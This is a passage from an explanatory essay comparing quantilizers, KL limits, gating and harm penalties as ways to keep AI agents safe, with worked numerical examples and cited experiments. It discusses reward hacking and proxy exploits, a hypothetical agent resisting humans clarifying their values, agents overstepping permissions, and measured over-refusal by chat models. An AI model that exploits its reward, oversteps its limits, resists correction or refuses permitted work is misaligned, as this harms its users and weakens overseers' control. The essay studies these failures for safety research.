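The fourth premise has experimental support. In Krakovna and colleagues' sushi world, some penalized agents took the dish away from a hungry person, which the unpenalized agent mostly avoided. Dampening can also make an agent worse. If the highest-scoring action is harmless but a few of the next best are not, a quantilizer will sometimes do harm that a maximizer would avoid. Designers can seldom tell when this is the case, so it is a poor reason to maximize.

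### Harm through negligence

Demski concedes that a mild optimizer may negligently cause a catastrophe that a low-impact agent would try hard to avoid. For example, if human porters sometimes prop open a fire door to save time, a quantilizer may do so more often, but a robot penalized heavily enough for open fire doors never does.

Demski finds negligence more acceptable and easier to fix than a search for gaps. This is plausible where designers can make ordinary behaviour safer, for example by leaving careless porters out of the base policy, but less so where even careful people regularly risk catastrophe.

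Turner has also become sceptical of impact penalties, including his own method, AUP. He once gave a 65% chance that some version of AUP would solve side effects for agents below human level across a very wide range of real tasks, but only a 25% chance that there is a simple formula for avoiding catastrophes. Among his concerns is that competition encourages developers to loosen a penalty until the agent becomes useful. With a powerful enough agent, the first developer to loosen it too far could cause a disaster. It is also unclear how limiting each agent's impact would stop many agents from together gradually changing the world in ways nobody wanted.

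After finishing his doctorate, Turner called AUP "pointless" for aligning artificial general intelligence. In 2024 he added that a robot built on a language model would probably understand that cleaning a room does not include breaking vases. It might still break one by misjudging its movements. He suggested that asking such an agent to check before doing anything drastic might be enough. In SABench, a similar instruction reduced collateral damage but did not eliminate it.

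Turner's worry about competition applies equally to dampening, because a developer can lower q as easily as a penalty weight. Demski accepts this, and dislikes any scheme that lets people trade safety for capability and relies on them to choose well. But he thinks the theory of mild optimization is more likely to identify the best setting, because quantilization seems theoretically neater than any impact measure. That is weak evidence about how either would work in practice.

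### A numerical comparison

Demski and Garrabrant use a heap of apples to explain the appeal of random choice. If the heap is large and only one apple is rotten, an apple picked at random is very likely safe. An agent that always picks the shiniest apple loses this protection if the rotten one is the shiniest.

Suppose an agent's ordinary actions have true values spread evenly from 0 to 100, and the proxy ranks them correctly. One other action, an exploit, has the highest proxy score of all but a true value of −5,000. The base policy takes it once in 10,000 decisions. Since a quantilizer makes an action at most 1/q times as likely, its average true value is about:

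100 − 50q − 0.5/q

The first two terms give the average value of the best fraction q of ordinary actions. The last term is the exploit's probability, 0.0001/q, multiplied by 5,000. For the settings below, the formula is accurate to within one point.

| Agent | Average true value |
| --- | --- |
| Copies the base policy (q = 1) | 49.5 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 90 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.01 | 49.5 |
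| Maximizer, penalty covers the exploit | 100 |
| Maximizer, penalty misses the exploit | −5,000 |

If the penalty misses the exploit with probability m, the maximizer's average is 100 − 5,100m. That average exceeds 90 only when m is below about 0.2%, or 1 in 510, so designers would need to be extremely confident in their penalty to prefer it.

Penalizing harms becomes even harder when there are more exploits. If 20 exploits share the same total probability of 1 in 10,000, the quantilizer does as well as before, because only the total matters. But the maximizer needs a penalty that covers all 20. If misses are independent, the chance of missing any particular exploit must be below about 0.01%.

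The comparison also depends on how bad the exploit is. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) notes that when agents exploit flaws in their rewards, the results are typically unintended but benign. If the exploit were worth 0 instead of −5,000, the quantilizer with q = 0.1 would average about 95, and the penalty would do better whenever its chance of a miss was below 5%. Designers could then also use a smaller q. With the best choice, about 0.014, the penalty would do better only if its chance of a miss was below 1.4%.

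Dampening does much worse if the exploit is common. Suppose the base policy takes it once in 100 decisions, and it is again worth −5,000. Copying the base policy averages about −0.5, and a quantilizer with q = 0.1 averages about −414, because a tenth of its actions are exploits. No q below 1 does better than copying. A penalized maximizer beats copying if its penalty misses the exploit less than about 2% of the time, which is ten times the earlier limit. Designers are also less likely to miss something that people do once in 100 decisions. Dampening therefore suits rare harms, while common ones are better handled with penalties.

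### What decides between the two

The numbers in the example were known, but real designers have to judge them from the kind of job the agent does.

A penalty is most reliable when the possible harms are few and easy to measure, such as duplicate payments or lane departures. However, designers should not rely too heavily on tests of the penalty. Demski and Garrabrant point out that an adversary planning to manipulate a measure has reason to wait until testing is over. Adversaries that arise from the system's own optimization may not appear until the system is powerful enough.

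How much an agent can gain by optimizing a proxy hard depends on the tail of the proxy's error. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), as that tail grows heavier relative to the true objective's, further optimization goes from useful to useless and then to harmful. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call the useless and harmful cases the weak and strong forms of the law. Dampening gives up real value when further optimization is useful, gives up almost nothing when further optimization is useless, and prevents a loss when it is harmful. Penalizing named harms changes which case applies only if the penalty removes the largest errors.

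The type of dampener also matters, since a limit on KL divergence can fail when the error is heavy-tailed. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proposes limiting the Rényi divergence, a family of measures with an adjustable order, α. For α above 1, these measures give more weight than KL divergence does to the largest increases in an action's probability. As α approaches infinity, they depend only on the largest increase, which a quantilizer caps at a factor of 1/q.

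Under a Rényi limit, the best policy reweights actions by a truncated power function of their reward, instead of the exponential function that a KL penalty produces. This reduces the influence of extreme rewards. The paper proves that the average proxy reward is bounded under any fixed Rényi limit. The proof covers tails heavier than a bell curve's but not those as heavy as a power law's. It also bounds only the proxy reward, so an agent could stay within the limit and still do harm that the proxy doesn't measure.

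Repeated decisions often favour penalties, because a quantilizer's risk of taking an exploit accumulates. An agent whose penalty misses the exploit takes it every time, so people are likely to notice quickly. If the base policy takes the exploit once in 10,000 decisions, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 takes it at random about once in 1,000. This may be tolerable if people can undo or absorb each loss. If the harm is irreversible, what matters is the chance of taking the exploit even once. Over 1,000 separate decisions, that chance is 63% for the quantilizer, compared with 9.5% for the base policy. A penalty with a 5% chance of missing the exploit is therefore much more dangerous than the quantilizer for one decision, but much safer over 1,000.

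### Whether the agent has a safe fallback

An agent that holds back from its task can also cause danger. A chat model that refuses a request usually does little harm, although a refusal could seriously harm someone asking how to treat an overdose. A self-driving car that stops in a motorway lane endangers its passengers and everyone behind it.

Suppose a self-driving car's sensors can't clearly identify an object ahead. Driving on carries a 1% risk of a crash, stopping in the lane 3%, and pulling onto the hard shoulder 0.2%. If the designers reduce the task reward to zero and do nothing else, nothing in the car's objective favors the shoulder over the lane. A penalty for predicted crashes would favor the shoulder. So would a dampener whose base policy is careful human driving, because careful drivers pull over.

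Dampening therefore requires that the agent's fallback behaviour be safe, not that doing nothing be safe. For driving, the fallback behaviour takes skill.

The conditions point in different directions for the seven designs:

| Design and typical job | Can designers list and measure the harms? | Errors in the proxy | Ordinary behaviour | Repeated decisions | Fallback | Better route |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
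| Quantilizer, courier | Only some | May be large, but q limits exposure | Mostly safe | Risk builds up over many trips | The courier's usual route | Dampening |
| Satisficer, parcel target | Only some | Extreme plans can still qualify | No base policy | Each step needs its own target | Stop at the target | Dampening, with rules for choosing among plans |
| Impact penalty, household robot | They can measure change, but not whether it is harmful | Gaps such as building a subagent | Not used | Effects may be delayed | Doing nothing, which is often unsafe | Penalty, in small and well-understood settings |
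| KL limit, chat model | Hard to list | Light-tailed in one test, but cheating is common | Mostly safe, but imperfectly imitated | One early switch can change a whole conversation | The original model's answer | Dampening |
| Gate, driving agent | Yes | Moderate, if the reward is progress along a route | Mostly safe | Constant | Stopping, which may be unsafe | Penalty, with gating near danger |
| Refusal, chat model | Topics, but not every wording | Small scoring errors can matter | Unsafe before safety training | Users can split up a harmful task | Refusing, usually safe | Penalty, with blunt refusal for the gravest topics |
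| Tool-using agent, office work | Destructive actions, but seldom exact permissions | Checkers miss extra actions | Often oversteps | Long tasks add opportunities | Asking or stopping, usually safe | Block named actions and ask about others |

A chat model can nearly always refuse, but its designers can't describe every dangerous answer. Driving agents are close to the opposite, because their designers can measure crashes but can't rely on stopping to be safe. A method that works well for one may therefore not suit the other.

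### How conservative the agent should be

Armstrong's *"How conservative" should the partial maximisers be?* argues that designers have no principled way to choose q. They can expect something between maximizing and copying the base policy to work best, but the best point depends on how the true objective responds to q, and nobody can write that objective down. In one possible world, true value collapses once q falls below some critical level. In another, q has to go much lower than that before the result is better than mediocre. Designers who could be in either world have no single setting that suits both.

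The exploit example has the same problem. The best q is about ten times the square root of the exploit's base probability, so it is 0.01 if the base policy takes the exploit once in a million decisions, 0.1 if once in 10,000, and 1 if once in 100. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 averages about 99 in the first case, 49.5 in the second, and −5,000 in the third.

One reader replied to Armstrong that a critical point should show up as a large gap in the scores the agent uses to rank its actions. Looking for such a gap would reveal an exploit with a score of 10,000, but not one with a score of 101, just above the best ordinary action.

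Designers who can assign probabilities to the worlds can do better than Armstrong suggests. If the three cases above are equally likely, the best q is about 0.58, which gives an average of about 42, compared with 33 for copying. The least safe base policy almost entirely determines this result. Without it, designers could set q at about 0.07 and average more than 90. So their effort is best spent finding out how bad ordinary behaviour might be.

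Armstrong thinks that pessimism, in which an agent acts on unfavourable assumptions about what it doesn't know, is even harder to set. Suppose such an agent unexpectedly finds a red button connected to nuclear weapons. Leaving the button alone is cautious if it launches the weapons and reckless if it cancels a launch. To choose well, the agent has to find out what the button does or ask someone who knows, because being more conservative won't help.

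### Using both routes together

Designers can sometimes combine the two approaches. Arbital's *Mild optimization*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, considers an advanced AI whose task is to paint one car pink. If the AI has only a low-impact goal, it may go to strange lengths to push its impact closer to zero, and so find any flaw in the impact measure. If it only optimizes mildly, it may pick an easy plan that happens to cover the galaxy in pink cars. If its goal is merely small, it may use enormous resources to become slightly more certain that the car is pink. An AI with all three restraints seems much more likely to paint the car and stop. Arbital still advises designers to fix every known flaw in each part rather than rely on the other parts to compensate.

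The exploit example shows how much a combination can help. Suppose the base policy takes one exploit once in 100 decisions and another once in 10,000, and each is worth −5,000. The designers notice the common exploit and penalize it heavily, but miss the rare one:

| Agent | Average true value |
| --- | --- |
| Maximizer with the penalty | −5,000 |
| Quantilizer without the penalty, q = 0.1 | −419 |
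| Quantilizer with the penalty, q = 0.1 | 90 |

Combining the routes also weakens Demski's fourth premise. Inside a quantilizer, a penalty only changes how the agent ranks its actions. Expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the base policy under any ranking, even if a faulty penalty moves the most harmful action to the top. This limit is weaker when the base policy is itself harmful, so the penalty should cover the harms that ordinary behaviour already causes.

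*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) combines the two routes differently. It defines the reward gap as the proxy reward minus the true one, and measures a policy's misalignment by the average size of this gap in the situations the policy reaches. The gap can't be observed directly, so the method weakens training updates where the gap is likely to be large. This resembles a gate that responds to doubt about the reward instead of predicted danger. Designers don't have to list harms, but they need the agent to be unsure about the reward where the gap is large, because the method wouldn't catch an exploit that the agent confidently overrates.

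### Treating a penalty as an example

Armstrong offers another way to make penalties more robust while the agent keeps optimizing. When designers penalize running over the baby, the robot should treat this as evidence about what else they might value. Similarly, a network trained on photographs of dogs learns to recognize dogs that weren't in those photographs.

Suppose the robot learns from other examples that designers value about one unfamiliar object in six, and that it loses 10 points for crushing a valued object. In Armstrong's gridworld, its best path takes nine turns and crushes two unfamiliar objects, for an expected score of −9 − 2 × 10/6, or about −12.3. Suppose a path that crushes only one object takes 11 turns, for an expected score of about −12.7. The shorter path scores slightly higher, so the robot takes it. If the robot instead learns that designers value one object in three,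 the scores become −15.7 and −14.3, and it takes the longer path.

The robot could also correct for the designers' overconfidence. In Armstrong's example, they first estimate that they value one object in twelve. After some breakages, they raise this to one in nine, and finally to one in six. They turn out to value one in three. A robot that has seen them underestimate repeatedly can go straight to the higher figure.

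This is the most direct answer to the nearest unblocked strategy problem, because the penalty now covers vases that nobody mentioned. It works only if the agent correctly represents the designers' uncertainty, including about things they have never thought of. Armstrong describes extending it beyond simple cases as aspirational.

Wei Dai objected that an agent with a permanently vague goal might waste enormous resources on things people could have valued but don't. It might also resist their attempts to work out what they really want, since their clarified values would no longer match its own. People would then need a reliable way to shut it down, and safety would depend mostly on that. Armstrong replied that some waste could be acceptable if it avoided the likely failure of an agent that is certain about its goal and maximizes the wrong one.

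## What each design gives up in capability

Developers may accept some loss of capability in exchange for safety, but they need to know how much. For dampening, a common measure is the number of bits of selection an agent applies beyond its base policy. An agent that keeps the better half of ordinary actions applies one bit, and one that keeps the best quarter applies two. A quantilizer that keeps the best fraction q of actions applies at most log₂(1/q) bits.

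### Bits of selection and the cost of sampling

A simple way to build a quantilizer is to estimate the score that marks the top fraction q, then draw actions from the base policy until one passes. This takes 1/q draws on average, so each extra bit doubles the computing cost. It also doubles the limit on expected harm:

| q | Bits | Average draws per choice | Limit on expected harm | Average rank of chosen action |
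| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 2 times the base policy's | 75th percentile |
| 0.1 | 3.3 | 10 | 10 times | 95th |
| 0.01 | 6.6 | 100 | 100 times | 99.5th |
| 0.001 | 10 | 1,000 | 1,000 times | 99.95th |

Best-of-N sampling selects a little less strongly for the same number of draws. Researchers often give its KL divergence from the base policy as ln N − (N − 1)/N nats, but Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) proved in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* that this is only an upper limit. For ten draws, the limit is 1.4 nats, or about 2 bits. If a model always gives the same answer, drawing ten changes nothing and the divergence is zero.

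The number of draws grows with the number of choices an agent makes. Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, tested a simulated robot arm that chose from up to 75 candidate movements every five steps. Over a 200-step task, a simulator had to score up to 3,000 candidates.

How capable a quantilizer is at a given number of bits depends on its base policy. If the base policy is people steering a coffee-making robot by joystick, and they succeed half the time, one bit is enough to make coffee reliably. If the base policy sends random commands to the motors, the robot mostly twitches on the floor. If it made coffee once in 10³⁰ attempts, the quantilizer would need about 100 bits, and no computer could draw the roughly 10³⁰ samples required.

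### Is a quantilizer just a maximizer with short strategies?

Ten bits is also the length of a string of ten zeros and ones. This suggests the argument that quantilizers perform about as well as a maximizer restricted to strategies with short descriptions. If so, people who already doubt that restricting an AI's output makes it safe should doubt quantilizers too.

The argument assumes a base policy that writes programs by tossing coins, so that a program of n bits has a probability of about 2⁻ⁿ:

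1. The best n-bit program makes up about 2⁻ⁿ of the base policy. A quantilizer with q no larger than this chooses only among programs that score at least as well.
2. Now list random samples from the base policy in a fixed order. A few times 2ⁿ samples will almost certainly include one from the top 2⁻ⁿ. Its position in the list takes n bits to write down, plus a constant number, so a maximizer allowed that many bits can name it and do at least as well as the worst program the quantilizer might choose.

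The constant is a problem for this argument. If describing the list and how to use it takes 20 bits, the two agents match only to within a factor of about a million in q. A match that loose is of very little use to designers of a quantilizer with q = 0.1, which applies 3.3 bits of optimization.

The coin-tossing base policy matters even more. Suppose "hand the job to a maximizer" is a 30-bit program, but people do it less than once in 2⁶⁰ decisions. A maximizer allowed 30 bits can choose it every time, while a quantilizer based on human behaviour, with q = 2⁻³⁰, chooses it less than once in a billion decisions. The argument also equates only the agents' scores. Their hidden harms can differ because a maximizer that finds one best string uses it every time, whereas a quantilizer spreads its choices.

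The argument is correct that a few bits of optimization add little capability, at least when the base policy is poor, but it doesn't show that quantilizers are unsafe.

### Whether usefulness and danger rise together

*Quantilizers and Generative Models*, the forum essay that called a quantilizer dangerous to the extent that it is powerful, also objects to the amount of computing power quantilizers need. It argues that developers would probably gain more by using that computing power to train a larger model for longer.

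A reader suggests training a student model on the selected outputs, so that developers do the sampling only once. Developers could repeat this with further students. If each student copied its examples perfectly, three rounds at q = 0.1 would reach the top thousandth of the original behaviour with ten draws per example in each round, instead of 1,000. But the limit on expected harm would still rise to 1,000 times the original behaviour's expected harm.

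The claim that danger grows as fast as usefulness describes the worst case, and even then selection can be worthwhile. Suppose a base policy completes a £100 job one time in ten and causes a £1 million accident once in a million attempts. Its average value is £10 − £1 = £9. At q = 0.1 the agent completes the job every time, and its expected accident cost is at most £10, so it is worth at least £90. In the worst case, benefit and risk both grow tenfold, but the benefit was much larger at the start. If accidents are unrelated to the score, the risk stays at £1 and the agent is worth £99. Selecting harder than this is a mistake, because at q = 0.01 the job still earns £100 while the limit on expected accident cost rises to £100.

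Usefulness can also grow by a larger factor than risk. Suppose a task has five steps and the base policy gets each one right half the time. It then completes the task once in 32 attempts. Keeping the better half of actions at every step makes success certain. Total harm at most doubles if it is the sum of separate harms from each step. As with Taylor's share trades, the advantage disappears if harm depends on the combination of steps.

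MIRI mentions another possibility, which Taylor calls targeted impact. Designers would require the quantilizer to have low impact only within a restricted domain they specify, and so gain more of the benefits of maximizing than of its costs. But *Quantilizers and Generative Models* says that this seems to lead to the same algorithm as ordinary quantilizing, and that the source of any improvement is unclear.

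### Where harder selection stops paying

Dampening gives up no capability if it only prevents selection beyond what *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the "hacking threshold", the point at which more selection starts to lower the true reward. This threshold can be low. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) cites a 2023 result in which best-of-N got worse beyond 16 samples, or at most 4 bits of selection, when a quarter of the preference labels were wrong. Real annotators disagree at about that rate.

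Khattar and colleagues measured what softer selection does to a robot arm. The arm handled objects while avoiding obstacles and simulated human hands. A simulator predicted the result of each candidate movement and scored it for safety and progress, and the researchers deliberately put errors into that simulator. They compared taking the best of 75 candidates with a softer rule:

probability of a candidate ∝ exp(β × score / typical spread of scores)

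At β = 0 the arm picks at random, and as β grows the rule approaches best-of-75. Each cell gives the share of episodes in which the arm finished the task without breaking a safety rule, then the share with a violation:

| Error in the simulator | Best of 75 | Softer rule, at the β shown |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Noisy object positions | 44.5%, 9.8% | 45.8%, 8.2% (β = 2) |
| Arm responds too weakly | 48.7%, 7.8% | 53.0%, 5.2% (β = 16) |
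| Arm responds too strongly | 47.8%, 9.5% | 52.2%, 7.2% (β = 8) |

With no selection, the figures were 43.8% and 10.3%. Here, dampening improved both safety and performance. The evidence is modest, though, because with 600 episodes per cell a gain of 4.3 points is only about one and a half standard errors, and these are favourable settings out of the four that the researchers tried. At β = 0.5, the arm lost most of the benefit of selection.

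### Google DeepMind's judgement

Shah and colleagues doubted in April 2025 that dampening was worth the loss in capability, because satisficers and quantilizers restrict an agent's planning and execution uniformly. The restriction therefore applies even where the agent's goal is accurate.

Limits on the planning horizon, such as MONA, seem more promising because they don't affect performance over short periods. An overseer's approval can restore much of the lost ability to plan ahead, since recognizing a good step is often easier than thinking of one. For example, a programmer may see that a test covers an important case even if they hadn't thought to write it.

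The judgement is an expectation that remains largely untested. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that most ways of limiting optimization have not been tried in frontier systems, with MONA the main exception, and call for more experiments. The judgement is also in tension with the KL penalty, a fairly uniform dampener that developers have used for years. Developers evidently find some restraint worth the lost capability, at least when the reward model is unreliable.

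Later statements by laboratories do not clearly reverse the judgement. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) groups its mitigations under training, safeguards while the model runs, monitoring after launch, AI control and trusted access. None of these categories is explicitly a limit on optimization, although training could include one. In July 2026, OpenAI found that better memory kept agents within their instructions for longer, which also favours fixing a specific weakness over making agents less persistent.

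### What penalties cost

An agent with a penalty keeps its full ability to search, but an impact penalty can block any task that requires a large change. Suppose a small repair is worth 10 and has an impact of 1, while rebuilding a flood barrier is worth 100 and has an impact of 40. A penalty of 5 per unit of impact leaves the repair with a net value of 5 but makes the barrier a net loss of 100, even if the agent builds it perfectly.

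Trained caution can overreach similarly. *ManagerBench* (2025) had language models choose between meeting an operational goal and avoiding harm. GPT-5 and Sonnet 4 usually avoided harming people, but they also tended to give up the goal when only inanimate objects were at risk. The study did not involve an impact penalty, so it is only indirect evidence about that design.

Tuning does not always remove the trade-off between blocking attacks and answering harmless requests. In *The Safety Operator* (2026), adding a safety instruction to a model cut successful attacks from 26.5% to 13.8% but raised over-refusal from 11.6% to 19.6%. In one set of runs that optimized how the instruction acted on the model, every version that reduced successful attacks also refused more harmless requests. The best compromise had 9.1% successful attacks and 20.9% over-refusal.

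*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) found a similar pattern across its training set-ups. Agents that became safer became less helpful, and a linear fit explained 77% of the variation. Yet a simple strategy of gathering information and then offering the user clear options, without acting, did well on both measures. The training data included models that scored highly on both, but training did not produce an agent that did. Some of the measured loss in helpfulness may therefore come from the training method rather than from safety itself.

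Penalties also require designers to measure harm, and a poor measurement can make a penalty useless. Khattar and colleagues tried to improve their robot's scores by fitting new weights for safety and progress. When object positions were noisy, the best fit gave safety a weight of zero. Safe completion rose from 45.5% to 47.7%, but violations rose too, from 8.5% to 9.2%. When the arm responded too weakly, the new weights made both rates worse.

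### The measured losses side by side

Only the two robot-arm results below come from the same set-up. The others come from different tasks and use different scales, so comparing their sizes does not show which design gives up more capability.

| Design | Task performance | Harm | Comparable? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Softer selection, robot arm that responds too weakly | Safe completion 48.7% → 53.0% | Violations 7.8% → 5.2% | Roughly, with the next row |
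| Reweighted safety score, same arm | Safe completion 54.2% → 48.8% | Violations 3.2% → 5.1% | Roughly, with the row above; 57 of the 60 tasks, starting from softer selection |
| Quantilizer, three simulated tasks | Beat a maximizer in three, clearly beat imitation in one | Included in the true score | No: separate game scores |
| Satisficer with a target for each step | Not measured | Not measured | No |
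| Impact penalty, SafeLife | From lower to 11% higher | Side effects 25% to 72% lower | No: game points |
| KL penalty, language model | No gain or loss at equal divergence | Not measured separately | No: a reward model stood in for people |
| Gated reward, driving | A third lower | Collisions two thirds lower | No: reward for progress along a route |
| Safety instruction, chat model | Over-refusal 11.6% → 19.6% | Successful attacks 26.5% → 13.8% | No: depends on the prompts |
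| Asking first, office agent | Goals met 13 to 17 points lower | Collateral damage 52% to 71% lower | No: nobody answered the agent's questions |

The quantilizer row has little in it, partly because few people have built a quantilizer. The forum wiki entry *Quantilization* describes it as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

### The dial between safety and capability

Nearly every design here has a setting that trades safety for capability, such as q, β or a penalty weight. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* describes a model in which developers will give up only a limited amount of usefulness for safety. Competition makes that amount smaller. Shah and colleagues add that one developer's restraint may achieve little if a less cautious one races ahead.

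The gains from lowering q are also easier to see than the risks. Lowering it from 0.1 to 0.01 improves results immediately. If the change raises the chance of a disaster from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 per task, a trial of 1,000 tasks will still show no disaster about nine times in ten.

An adjustable trade-off between safety and capability does not disqualify a design, since ordinary precautions involve one too. Longer testing delays a product, and human approval slows an agent down. A design should be judged on how much capability its safe setting gives up and whether outsiders can check that setting. Researchers call the loss from using the safe version its alignment tax. The tax is infinite for a quantilizer whose base policy never succeeds at the task, because no amount of extra time or computing will help it succeed.

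Sampling slightly discourages lowering q, because a tenfold reduction requires ten times as much computation per choice. Lowering a KL penalty requires no comparable increase, and training a student model on a quantilizer's selected outputs removes most of the extra computation that discourages lowering q. An explicit limit would at least give inspectors something to check. *Safety Game* (2025) gives a language model a safety budget and finds a smooth tradeoff between safer answers and wider coverage as the budget changes. But the external safety classifier in one of its tests agreed with human labels only 75% of the time, so the budget can differ from the actual risk.

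### Whether targeted gating costs less

A gate directly addresses Google DeepMind's objection because it restrains the agent only where it predicts danger. Suppose dampening everywhere reduces an agent's performance by 10%. A gate that removes 80% of the task's value in the 2% of situations that are dangerous reduces performance by only 1.6%. False alarms raise the loss to about 5.5% if the gate also closes in 5% of safe situations. If it closes in more than roughly 11% of them, the loss is greater than from dampening everywhere.

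The uncertainty deduction in *From Curiosity to Caution* improved accuracy on school maths, which supports the targeted approach. The driving results are less encouraging because the gated car lost a third of its reward.

A gate also depends on its predictions, and an agent that searches more options finds more of the errors in them. Khattar and colleagues examined a filter that discarded every movement the simulator predicted to be unsafe, then chose the highest-scoring one left. With noisy object positions, the filter chose a movement that was actually unsafe in 95 decisions when it had 5 candidates and in 161 when it had 75. Part of the increase may arise because the count of 95 excludes 268 decisions in which none of the five candidates looked safe. But with both errors in the arm's response, where no decisions were excluded, the filter also chose unsafe movements that the simulator had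 predicted to be safe more often when it had more candidates. Designers who rely on a gate to preserve capability may still need to limit how many options the agent searches.
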